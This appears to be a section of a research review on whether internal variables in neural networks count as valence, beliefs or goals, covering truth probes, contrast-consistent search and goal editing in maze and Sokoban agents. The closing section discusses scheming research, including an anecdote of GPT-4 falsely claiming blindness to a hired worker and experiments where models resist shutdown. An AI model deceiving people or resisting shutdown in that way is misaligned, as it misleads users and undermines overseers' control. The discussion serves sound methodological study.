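The results refute the label "valence of the realised outcome", if it means a single number that depends only on what happened. If that label were right, the readout would be the same for announced and unannounced twins with the same information about the score. But in all four models, the readout depended on whether the score was announced.

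The label "value-related" is still justified, though mostly by the results from the trained model. Before training, the readout failed the team's own 10% threshold in every model, and the growing gap before the wind appeared in only three of the four. For those models, "outcome information, weighted by how the model learned it" would be a safer description.

Li and colleagues note that their results also fit constructs in which expectation is part of the state. According to appraisal theories of emotion, an event's emotional effect depends on how a person evaluates it in light of what they wanted and expected, so two people with the same result can reasonably feel differently about it. Revising the label this way is justified only if it predicts something new, since almost any difference between the twins would fit the claim that history matters. One version predicts that an announced reward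 should have less effect on arrival than a surprising one, because the readout measures how far an outcome exceeds or falls short of expectations. In Qwen3-4B, outcomes were easier to read after a warning (AUROC 0.830 against 0.670), which suggests the opposite, while in GPT-oss they were slightly harder to read (0.886 against 0.942). Neither result is decisive, because AUROC measures ranking and not size. A better test would give warnings with stated odds, such as a 20% or an 80% chance of a good tile, and check whether the same outcome gets a lower readout when the model had better reason to expect it.

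The verdict also doesn't automatically extend to the axis that Han and colleagues found. They computed their directions from artificially generated games that ended with a move onto a rewarded, punished or neutral tile, while Li and colleagues compared winds that the model couldn't avoid. When Li and colleagues applied the original procedure to their trained model, the resulting direction retained 0.75 of its excess across histories at one token position, up from 0.22 before training, but didn't carry over at all at the other position they tried. This version of the axis may therefore be closer to a measure of the outcome than the direction that failed. But "functional welfare" is a claim about how things are going overall, not about a single outcome, so testing it would require twins that reach the same overall position by different routes.

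Jhaveri and colleagues rebuilt the axis in Gemma 3 27B to check whether it agrees with other signs of distress. While repeatedly rejecting the model's answers, they measured the axis alongside emotion probes, the model's self-reports and a judge's ratings of its frustration. All the measures moved towards distress, but they differed on which situation was worst. The axis and the judge's ratings showed the most distress for rejected everyday requests, the self-reports for a user who kept changing the requirements, and a desperation probe for a user in crisis. Jhaveri and colleagues take this as a sign of several related states rather than one.

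An operator who used such a direction as a welfare indicator would have to compare readouts from conversations in which the model learned different things at different times. In the maze, two games with the same score could have different readouts just because one came with a warning. A lower readout in one conversation is therefore not enough to conclude that it went worse than another.

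## When an internal variable counts as a belief

The name "valence" was hard to test partly because people disagree about what valence should do. Philosophers and decision theorists have worked out in much more detail what a belief should do. It should usually be true, fit with the holder's other beliefs and guide their actions. From this account, Herrmann and Levinstein developed four criteria for an internal variable: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A variable can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

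The researchers looked for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of measuring them from outside seemed unsuitable. To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, an economist can offer them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can read and edit its activations directly.

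### The four criteria

Accuracy means the readout should mostly be right on subjects the model ought to know. We attribute beliefs to a successful system partly because true beliefs would explain its success. If a model's internal labels were often wrong and this made no difference to its performance, calling them beliefs would explain nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this criterion with the principle of charity, a rule for interpreting someone whose language we don't know. We assume the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, but we don't assume this about monetary policy. So a model can meet the criterion and still have many false beliefs.

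Coherence means that the readouts should fit together as probabilities. If P(A) is the readout for a sentence A, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

P(A) + P(not A) = 1,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B,

P(A) = P(A′) if A′ is a rewording of A.

Suppose the readout is 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.8 for "Proust was a French author". Under the rules of probability, the readout for the two sentences joined by "and" can be at most 0.8, because the joined sentence implies each of them. It must also be at least 0.7, because the readout for the two joined by "or" equals 0.9 + 0.8 minus the "and" readout, and it can't exceed 1. People break these rules too, so a few violations don't disqualify a variable. A researcher can measure how far the readouts depart from the rules, for example by averaging the distance between P(A) + P(not A) and 1, where P is the readout.

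Uniformity means that one way of reading the variable should work on every subject, from the locations of cities to the qualities of a job candidate. This requirement is mostly practical, because researchers can check a probe only on questions with known answers but want to use it on others. If the truth direction reversed between geography and arithmetic, the model would still track truth in some sense, but researchers couldn't read its beliefs on a new subject. Better probing methods can help. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers when sentences were logically more complex, so a rule for choosing the layer might work across sentences where a fixed layer fails.

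The use criterion requires that the model draw on the variable as an agent draws on its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that a record player costs $50 in one shop and $75 in another, and asking which to buy to save money. The researcher then shifts the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false". If the model now recommends the $75 record player on the grounds that it is cheaper, it has used the variable as a belief. Such tests are hard to design in general because the effects of a belief depend on the believer's goals. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from knowing the truth, but they give different answers.

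| Criterion | Result that would count against "belief" | What could meet this criterion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readout is at chance on facts the model reliably gets right. | "Appears in textbooks", if all the test sentences are uncontroversial |
| Coherence | A sentence and its negation both get high readouts, although the model's answers about them are consistent. | "True in the world of a certain novel" |
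| Uniformity | A probe trained on some subjects fails on another that the model knows equally well. | "Contains the word 'not'" |
| Use | Editing the readout changes no decision that depends on the fact. | "The reply should be in French" |

Researchers can test coherence without knowing any of the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the readouts for those two claims should add up to 1. But this also means that a coherence test can't distinguish the real world from any other consistent one. If we fill in every detail of a novel's world, each sentence is either true or false there, and all four formulas hold.

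### Why the early truth probes failed

Each early probe relied on a single criterion. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt two of these probing methods for Meta's LLaMA 30b.

Azaria and Mitchell had relied on accuracy. They trained their probes on labelled statements about several subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on a subject left out of training. The rebuilt probes passed this test, with accuracies between 69% and 97%, but as described earlier, they failed on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the results by layer and training data.

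| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

The extra training used the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies. Without it, the probes were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing because about half the negated sentences were true. The probes apparently judged many sentences as if the "not" weren't there.

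A later finding by Bürger and colleagues, which Friedman and Duede (2026) describe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, suggests how this could happen. Models seem to have one truth direction that works for all sentences and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Suppose activations have two entries, with the first higher for true sentences of either kind and the second higher for true affirmative sentences and false negated ones.

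| Sentence | Activation | Readout along (2, 4) | Readout along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The difference of means for affirmative sentences alone is (2, 4), which ranks false negated sentences above true ones. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, the difference is (2, 0), which ranks true sentences above false ones in both groups.

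The extra training added 550 negated sentences, which were only about 3% of the training data. In the example, adding so few would change the direction only from (2, 4) to about (2, 3.7), which would still classify negated sentences backwards. The real probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than a difference of means, but their failure after the extra training is still weak evidence that LLaMA lacked a general truth direction. Friedman and Duede report that later work seems to have overcome many of these problems and found a clear linear structure for truth in large enough models.

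Burns and colleagues had relied on coherence instead. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no truth labels, only pairs made up of a sentence and its negation. If the probe's outputs for the two are p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, but only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in their study with the same basic design as LLaMA.

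Levinstein and Herrmann's versions of these probes achieved very low losses, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers can flip the scale of any probe that scores lower. At the fourth layer from the end, the average output was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. A probe that gives 0.99 to every affirmative sentence and 0.01 to every negated one has a loss of only 0.0001, regardless of which sentences are true.

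Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardising the activations of each kind of sentence separately, which didn't work on the new data. Their own pairs were longer and more structured, so the failure may not carry over to them. But no refinement of this kind can make coherence sufficient, because other properties obey the same rule. For example,

P(A is true and widely believed) + P(A is false or not widely believed) = 1.

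A probe's probabilities can be accurate without being the model's own degrees of belief. In contrast-consistent search, outputs of 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation have a loss of 0.16, so training pushes the probe towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model may be. With labelled data, the probe learns whatever best predicts the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them or trade on them.

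### Testing all four criteria together

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for belief-like variables. It tests language models against all four criteria, using linear probes with controls on whole activations and on single attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. In large models, the probes tracked truth well, and steering along their directions reliably changed behaviour. Training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads.

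Controls such as random labels guard against a probe that learns the task by itself. Varied training data make it unlikely that the direction depends on a cue found in only one subject, and the steering results show that the direction can affect behaviour. But a direction that tracks "what most people believe" or "the answer the model finds most probable" could produce the same results if that property coincides with truth in every subject. Testing on common misconceptions would help separate these properties from truth. Steering also does not show that the unmodified model relies on the direction. Showing that would take a removal or interchange test.

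The result on uniformity may help explain a disagreement in earlier work. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites studies in which truth directions carried over to new subjects and even to strategic deception, and others in which they did not. Some researchers concluded from the failures that models encode several distinct notions of truth. As the example with two entries shows, a probe trained on one kind of sentence can miss a general direction that a probe trained on several kinds would find, so both sets of results could be correct.

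Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for coherence, so it is unclear how much moderate coherence counts against the name "belief". Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence partly with calibrated probes, whose outputs match how often the sentences are true. Because calibration fits a probe to the labels, some of the incoherence might come from the probe. It would help to compare the probes' readouts with the model's own answers. If the model often answers that both a sentence and its negation are true, its beliefs may be incoherent, and the probes may be measuring them correctly. If its answers are consistent and the readouts aren't, the answers must depend on something other than what the probes measure.

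Some apparent incoherence may also come from assuming that a model treats every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, and found that the signal for falsehood isn't always the reverse of the signal for truth. If the probabilities of "true" and "false" are both 0.1 for a statement about an invented town, P(A) + P(not A) is 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 is the probability of "neither". Before explaining incoherence this way, researchers should check that the model also declines to answer questions about such statements.

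Asking a model the same question many times is a poor test of coherence. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) shows that mild interference from the surrounding text can make a model abandon even an answer it had given with perfect consistency. Answers were more resistant when the model also answered related questions coherently. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change over time. The standard Bayesian rule is that after learning E, the new probability of A should equal the old probability of A given E. Under this rule, interference that contains no real evidence about a fact should hardly change a readout of belief in it.

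### Whose belief it is

Language models need to keep track of what people believe. If a story says that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, a high readout for "the cup is blue" might reflect Anna's belief rather than the model's. Researchers could miss this error if they tested a truth probe only on plain factual statements.

Language models seem to represent the beliefs of characters in a story. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained a separate probe on each attention head to read what a story's protagonist believed. Probes on most heads did no better than the baseline, but some in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Probes on certain heads could also distinguish all four combinations of the protagonist's beliefs and those of an all-knowing observer.

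*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models. The readouts improved with model size and, especially in smaller models, with fine-tuning. Probes with shuffled labels stayed at chance. But changing the prompt without changing its meaning could make the readouts of other people's beliefs less accurate, which counts against coherence.

A probe can't show how the model connects Anna with the colour blue. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al.) describes a mechanism for making such connections. An earlier token holds a piece of information, called the "payload", and an "address" that identifies it. A later token holds a matching "pointer". Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to the later token. A variable in this mechanism may contain only the address of a belief, so a name like "Anna's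 belief" could be wrong even if changing the variable changes the model's output about Anna.

*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* used interchange to look for how three models distinguish "Anna believes the cup is blue" from "the cup is red". It found a slot that holds a value, such as a colour, and a separate router that selects whether the answer should come from the character's belief or from reality. Using the slot's belief directions on questions about reality, or the reverse, had 87–95% of the full effect, compared with a floor of 3%. The router's directions hardly transferred, with effects of 0–16%. So the slot doesn't seem to mark whose view its value belongs to. A researcher who had tested it only on questions about Anna might have named it "Anna's belief", but "value to report" would be better.

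Even the "reality" in these stories is only what the text states, which may differ from what the model itself takes to be true. A better test would use a real fact. Suppose a story places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a character, Tom, believes it is in Berlin. A readout of Tom's belief should favour Berlin, a readout of the story's facts should favour Rome, and a readout of the model's own belief about the actual tower should still favour Paris.

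The same distinction matters in conversations with users. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports research in which models didn't reliably acknowledge that a user held a false belief. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* then tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief and found that the weakness was much smaller or absent with some wordings. A model that fails to acknowledge a user's belief may therefore still represent it.

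### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Interpretationists, such as Dennett, attribute beliefs to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well, whatever its internal variables. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder turned this view into a test. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings. In one setting, a model might estimate the probability that a patient has chronic kidney disease, decide whether to test them, and accept or refuse a bet that they have it. The other two settings were the deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of the results of social science experiments.

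Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability p of "yes" follows

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α + β ln[z / (1 − z)],

where α and β are constants and β is positive. With α = 1.386 and β = 2, the model says "yes" 20% of the time when z is 0.2, 50% when z is one third, and 80% when z is 0.5. One third is therefore its decision threshold. This is also the right threshold for a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, because the expected gain, 2z − (1 − z), is positive only when z is above one third.

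The researchers estimated a single hidden number, z, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80–95% of the time and explained 60–90% of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

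The test could have refuted the belief description, because no single z could predict a model's answers if they were unrelated across questions. But the basic version fits α and β separately for each question, so a model could apply a different threshold to a bet than to an equivalent question about error costs and still be predictable. Some weaker models did this. In a stricter version, Smolin and Wilder used the same α and β for all framings and predicted answers for a framing or setting that they had left out of training. Predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but became much less accurate for weaker ones.

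Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone, but hypothetical bets were informative even though nobody paid the models. This weakens their case for relying on internal evidence. The results cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, so they don't show whether one estimate would also predict behaviour over a long task.

The estimate also varies within a single model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case in five different ways, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. A probe that reads an activation before the reasoning begins may therefore miss the belief that guides the decision.

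### What would refute each view

People who disagree about whether models have beliefs also disagree about which evidence matters. Chalmers argues for inferring a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to finish a task, from facts about its computation and perhaps its environment. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes "thought logging", which would record as many of an AI system's attitudes as possible over time. A thought logger would have to find both the sentence and the system's attitude to it, so a truth probe does only a small part of this job, detecting the attitude to a sentence the researcher supplies.

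One objection is that a model may have no unique list of beliefs and desires. If several lists explain its behaviour equally well, a logger's choice between them reflects its designer's assumptions. Chalmers could respond by adding constraints, for example that the system is roughly rational. Building two loggers independently under the same constraints would then be a fair test. If they gave incompatible lists for the same model and neither predicted its behaviour better, that would count against the project.

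Friedman and Duede argue that internal evidence needs support from behaviour in many different situations. Their main concern is that a variable may reflect acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as good enough to act on, perhaps without believing it. A climber may believe that an old rope is sound but treat it as unsafe on a cliff, then use it to tie up a parcel. Unlike belief, which should depend on the evidence, acceptance depends on what is at stake. An acceptance-like variable might meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, since it could be mostly accurate, reasonably coherent, present across topics and used in decisions.

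A crossed test could separate belief from acceptance by varying the stakes and the evidence independently. If a readout fell when the penalty for mistakes rose, it would need the name "acceptance" instead, just as such a readout would need a different name on the claim sheet for "confidence". Smolin and Wilder's behavioural results are some evidence against acceptance in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined in detail. When they varied the payoffs from 2:1 to 19:1, the model applied thresholds close to the instructed ones to a single estimate. These results don't show that a particular direction inside the model contains the estimate.

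Friedman and Duede also mention fragmentation, the view that someone can have different beliefs in different contexts. For example, a person might recall a fact in a quiz but forget it when planning a journey. On this view, a variable that works in only some contexts could still be a belief, although it would meet the uniformity criterion poorly. Anyone making this claim would have to say in advance which contexts belong together so that it could be tested.

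For an interpretationist, a failed probe refutes only a claim about where the belief is stored. The belief description fails if simpler descriptions predict the model's behaviour equally well. Removal and interchange tests matter more to a representationalist, who thinks that a belief must be an internal state with content. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents (programs that use a language model to act) can meet this requirement with beliefs written in plain English. A researcher could test such a belief by editing the sentence and seeing whether the agent's plans change. Psychofunctionalists, who tie mental states to the organisation of human psychology, might still deny that the agent has beliefs, because its internal workings are so different from a person's.

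Some sceptics argue that language models don't have beliefs because they only predict which words come next. Murray Shanahan allows that a model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but says that Wikipedia doesn't literally know that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the sceptics' argument confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text may predict it better by tracking what is true. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann accept that whether models do have them is largely an empirical question.

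The criterion of use is the most relevant to the encyclopedia comparison, because a model might use a fact about Burundi to plan a route, whereas Wikipedia only stores it. If editing the variable that encodes the fact changed the route and the model's other conclusions about the region to match, the comparison would be much weaker. Shanahan also requires a believer to update its beliefs in response to evidence from the world, so a stronger test would give the model a map that contradicts the stored fact and check whether both the variable and the route change.

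## When an internal variable counts as a goal

We can't predict what an agent will do from its beliefs alone, because the effects of a belief depend on the agent's goals. A goal variable would represent the outcome the agent acts to bring about, but three simpler things can look like one: a copy of the instruction, a signal for the next action, and a learned habit.

Suppose an agent moves around a grid where the target is usually in the east. The table shows the direction we would read from each kind of variable.

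| Situation | Goal | Next action | Instruction | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to go east, and the way is clear | East | East | East | East |
| Told to go east, but a wall forces a first step north | East | North | East | East |
| Told to go north, and the way is clear | North | North | North | East |
| Told to go east, but heads for something in the north instead | North | North | East | East |

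A researcher who tests only the first situation can't tell the four apart. The other situations suggest what a variable must do to count as a goal, and what would show that it isn't one.

| A goal variable should | Result that would refute the name |
|---|---|
| Keep its value while the route changes | The readout changes when a wall forces a detour to the same target. |
| Follow what the agent pursues | The readout stays on the instructed target while the agent persistently pursues another. |
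| Combine with beliefs to select actions | The readout favours the same move wherever the agent takes the target and the walls to be. |
| Redirect competent behaviour when edited | After the edit, the agent wanders, gets stuck at the first wall, or takes one step towards the new target and turns back. |

### Measuring goals from behaviour

The simplest evidence for a goal is that it predicts what the agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea, which they take from Dennett, into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness:

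MEG = maximum over β of the average of Σ [ln p_β(d) − ln(1/n)].

Here d is the action the agent chose, n is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over its decisions. The term p_β(d) is the probability that an agent with the proposed goal would choose d, and β sets how reliably that agent picks the better action.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting β also predicts 80%, so the average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, as does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

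A mouse may also miss the cheese because it has a poor sense of smell. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore takes a model's abilities into account when measuring its goal-directedness. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report that this measure differed from task performance and generalised across tasks.

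Even a perfect fit doesn't single out one goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents that had to reach any square in a goal region, and enlarged the region step by step. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so their behaviour fit the goal of reaching only those squares. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call the difficulty of distinguishing one goal from a more finely specified one the demarcation problem. They argue that it affects probes as much as behavioural tests.

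We can often distinguish between two possible goals with another experiment. For example, if we block the nearest squares, an agent trying to reach any goal square should go to another one. But there will always be a more specific goal that nobody has tested.

Means and ends are also hard to separate. If the mouse can get the cheese only by opening a hatch, and opening it guarantees the cheese, the mouse scores at least as high for "open the hatch" as for "get the cheese". To see which was its goal, we would have to offer it cheese it could reach without opening the hatch.

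Mistaken beliefs also make it harder to infer a goal from behaviour, since an agent that walks into a dead end may be pursuing its goal with a wrong map. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves limits on what we can infer from an agent's behaviour when its internal model differs from its environment. A system could also behave well during a test because good behaviour serves some other goal.

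Behavioural researchers can reply that behaviour identifies the goal in principle under strong assumptions, such as that the agent acts optimally and the experimenter can redesign its environment at will. Arghal and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold for language models. MacDermott and colleagues accept that looking inside a network could have advantages, but in 2024 they considered behavioural measures more practical.

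### Moving the target inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to edit a goal inside an agent. Another team had trained the network to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the corner anyway.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, whose cells correspond to positions in the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values near the cheese. They replaced these channels' values with values from other mazes, a form of interchange. The network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels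 therefore also affect behaviour through something besides the cheese's location.

The team could also redirect the network by raising a single activation out of 32,768. The network then often found its way through the maze to the corresponding square. The typical probability of each correct step on the direct path averaged 0.647 after an edit to one channel and 0.695 after an edit to all 11. Even at 0.695 per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move is less than 3%. Moving the real cheese worked better, and squares far from the route to the top-right corner were hard to target.

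These results show that the channels affect where the network goes, but "goal" may still be the wrong name. If the channels record where the network detects cheese, editing them would also redirect it. Another of the team's experiments favours this reading. They computed the difference between activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network seek cheese less, often as if it could no longer detect the cheese, but adding it did not make the network seek cheese more. If the difference represented a desire for cheese, we would expect adding it to have some effect. "Cheese location" is the safer name until someone shows that the channels stop marking the cheese when the network heads for the corner.

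The network's behavior also looks partly like a habit. Whether it went to the cheese depended on its straight-line distance from the cheese, even after the team controlled for the number of steps through the maze. The behavior of an agent that combined a goal with knowledge of the walls should depend mainly on the number of steps.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game without a built-in model of it. For each square, their probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

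The predictions for all the squares together form a plan, which the researchers edited. They built levels with a short and a long route and steered the activations towards the long one. With edits at the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts when they edited its own path and 80.6% when they edited a box's path. With random directions of similar length, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

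In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on harder levels. They scored their probes with F1, which combines the share of cases a probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 100.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
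| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The success rate for box directions rises to 82.5% if an edit only has to work for at least one of the three alternative directions. Of the four variables, the next target is the closest to a goal, and it had the lowest F1 and the weakest effect. So the evidence that these networks represent plans is much better than the evidence that they represent goals.

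When the team stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. Something outside the edited plan must have kept the agent working towards a solution, but that could be either a goal variable or a large set of habits.

Changing the agent's move by editing a variable doesn't show that the variable is a plan either. In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) edited individual channels. Edits to one group of next-action channels worked in 99.7% of cases, compared with 88.1% for the channels that hold the planned paths. A researcher who looked only at these rates would mistake the next-action channels for the plan, although they predict little beyond the next move.

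Erasing stored information separated the two better. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Group size doesn't explain the difference, because erasing what a random 37 of the path channels had stored still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

The network builds its plan by extending paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and a few channels mostly mark where the targets are. Adding a false mark to those channels would test for a goal more directly. If the agent pushed a box to the false target, that would show that the channels at least guide where it pushes boxes, though, as with the cheese, they might represent a belief about where the targets are rather than a goal.

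### A language model in a grid world

A Sokoban network learns one task from rewards, whereas a language model usually gets its goal from a prompt. Arghal and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move from A to G in as few steps as possible on a grid written as text. The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

The team then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't alter the difficulty, and none significantly affected the model's success or accuracy. The estimated effects across 300 pairs of grids were also small. So the model doesn't seem to have a strong habit like the maze network's preference for one corner.

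The agent was less consistent about keys. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in every run. When the team removed the door, which made the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. The 75% is less striking than it sounds, because it covers so few moves and because even a random step on an open grid often brings the agent closer to the key. In another grid, where two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

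Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. But their prompt explained keys and doors and stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening the door. That passage alone might explain the detours, and running the test without it would show whether it does.

To find out what the model represents, the team trained probes on activations from just before and just after its written reasoning. From these activations and a cell's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network was right about 70% of the time, while a linear probe was right only 39% of the time on one grid size. The resulting maps were blurred, but the most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

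The prompt contains the whole grid, so the decoded map could be just a blurred copy of it. But if the model acts on this map, its mistakes on the real grid should make sense on the map. On average, 57.9% of those mistakes were optimal moves on the decoded map. Overall, however, the real grid fitted the model's behaviour better, since about 87% of moves were optimal on it, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. The fit improved when the team allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this is weak support because allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal.

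After reasoning, the accuracy of the probes' maps fell from 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to predict. A decoder trained to predict the next ten moves got the first one right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from after. It got all of the first five moves right more often using activations from before the reasoning, but still only 7.3% of the time.

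The team compared this with random guessing, which would succeed 0.1% of the time. That baseline is low because paths often continue in a straight line. If 60% of moves repeat the previous one, a decoder that picks one direction at random and predicts it for all five moves will be right 3.2% of the time (0.25 × 0.6⁴).

A goal should keep its value until the agent reaches the target, so the loss of map information counts somewhat against calling the decoded location a goal. But the information may have moved to a form or position that the probes miss, and the distance to the goal became slightly easier to decode. The model also receives the grid again before every move, so it may not need to retain the goal's location once it has chosen a step.

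The study copied whole activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, rather than editing the decoded goal location. Copying them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers did change it, but only when done at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. In 144 control runs where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same.

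Copying every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so the result doesn't reveal which variable guides the model. The single-layer failures don't show that the decoded location is unused, because the original information may have survived at other tokens. The study therefore supports the claim that the goal's approximate location can be decoded, but not yet that the model uses this representation as a goal. To show that, researchers would have to change only the decoded location, repeat the edit before each move, and see the model navigate around walls to the new square.

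### Scheming and ape language

The difference between a goal and an instruction matters for claims that AI models scheme, or covertly and strategically pursue goals that people don't want them to have. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which convinced many researchers that apes could learn language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs in which he repeatedly begged for an orange.

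Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research has relied too heavily on striking anecdotes, with too few controls and no clear account of what would count as scheming. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a test designed to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and browsed the web for the model.

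In many experiments, the prompt tells the model to pursue a goal above everything else, then includes information that conflicts with it, such as a plan to shut the model down. If the model resists, it may only be following its first instruction. Summerfield and colleagues propose testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one where the model has to recommend one dessert but is then told that another is better. The same control would work for an internal variable. If a "self-preservation" readout is just as high in the dessert story, it probably tracks conflicting instructions.

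Researchers who run these experiments answer that a single case can be enough for some claims. One well-documented violation, for example, refutes a developer's claim that its model never breaks a rule, with no need for a control group. Claims about how often models scheme, or why, need controls. Summerfield and colleagues also concede that their comparison does not hold in one respect, because AI models' abilities are growing fast.

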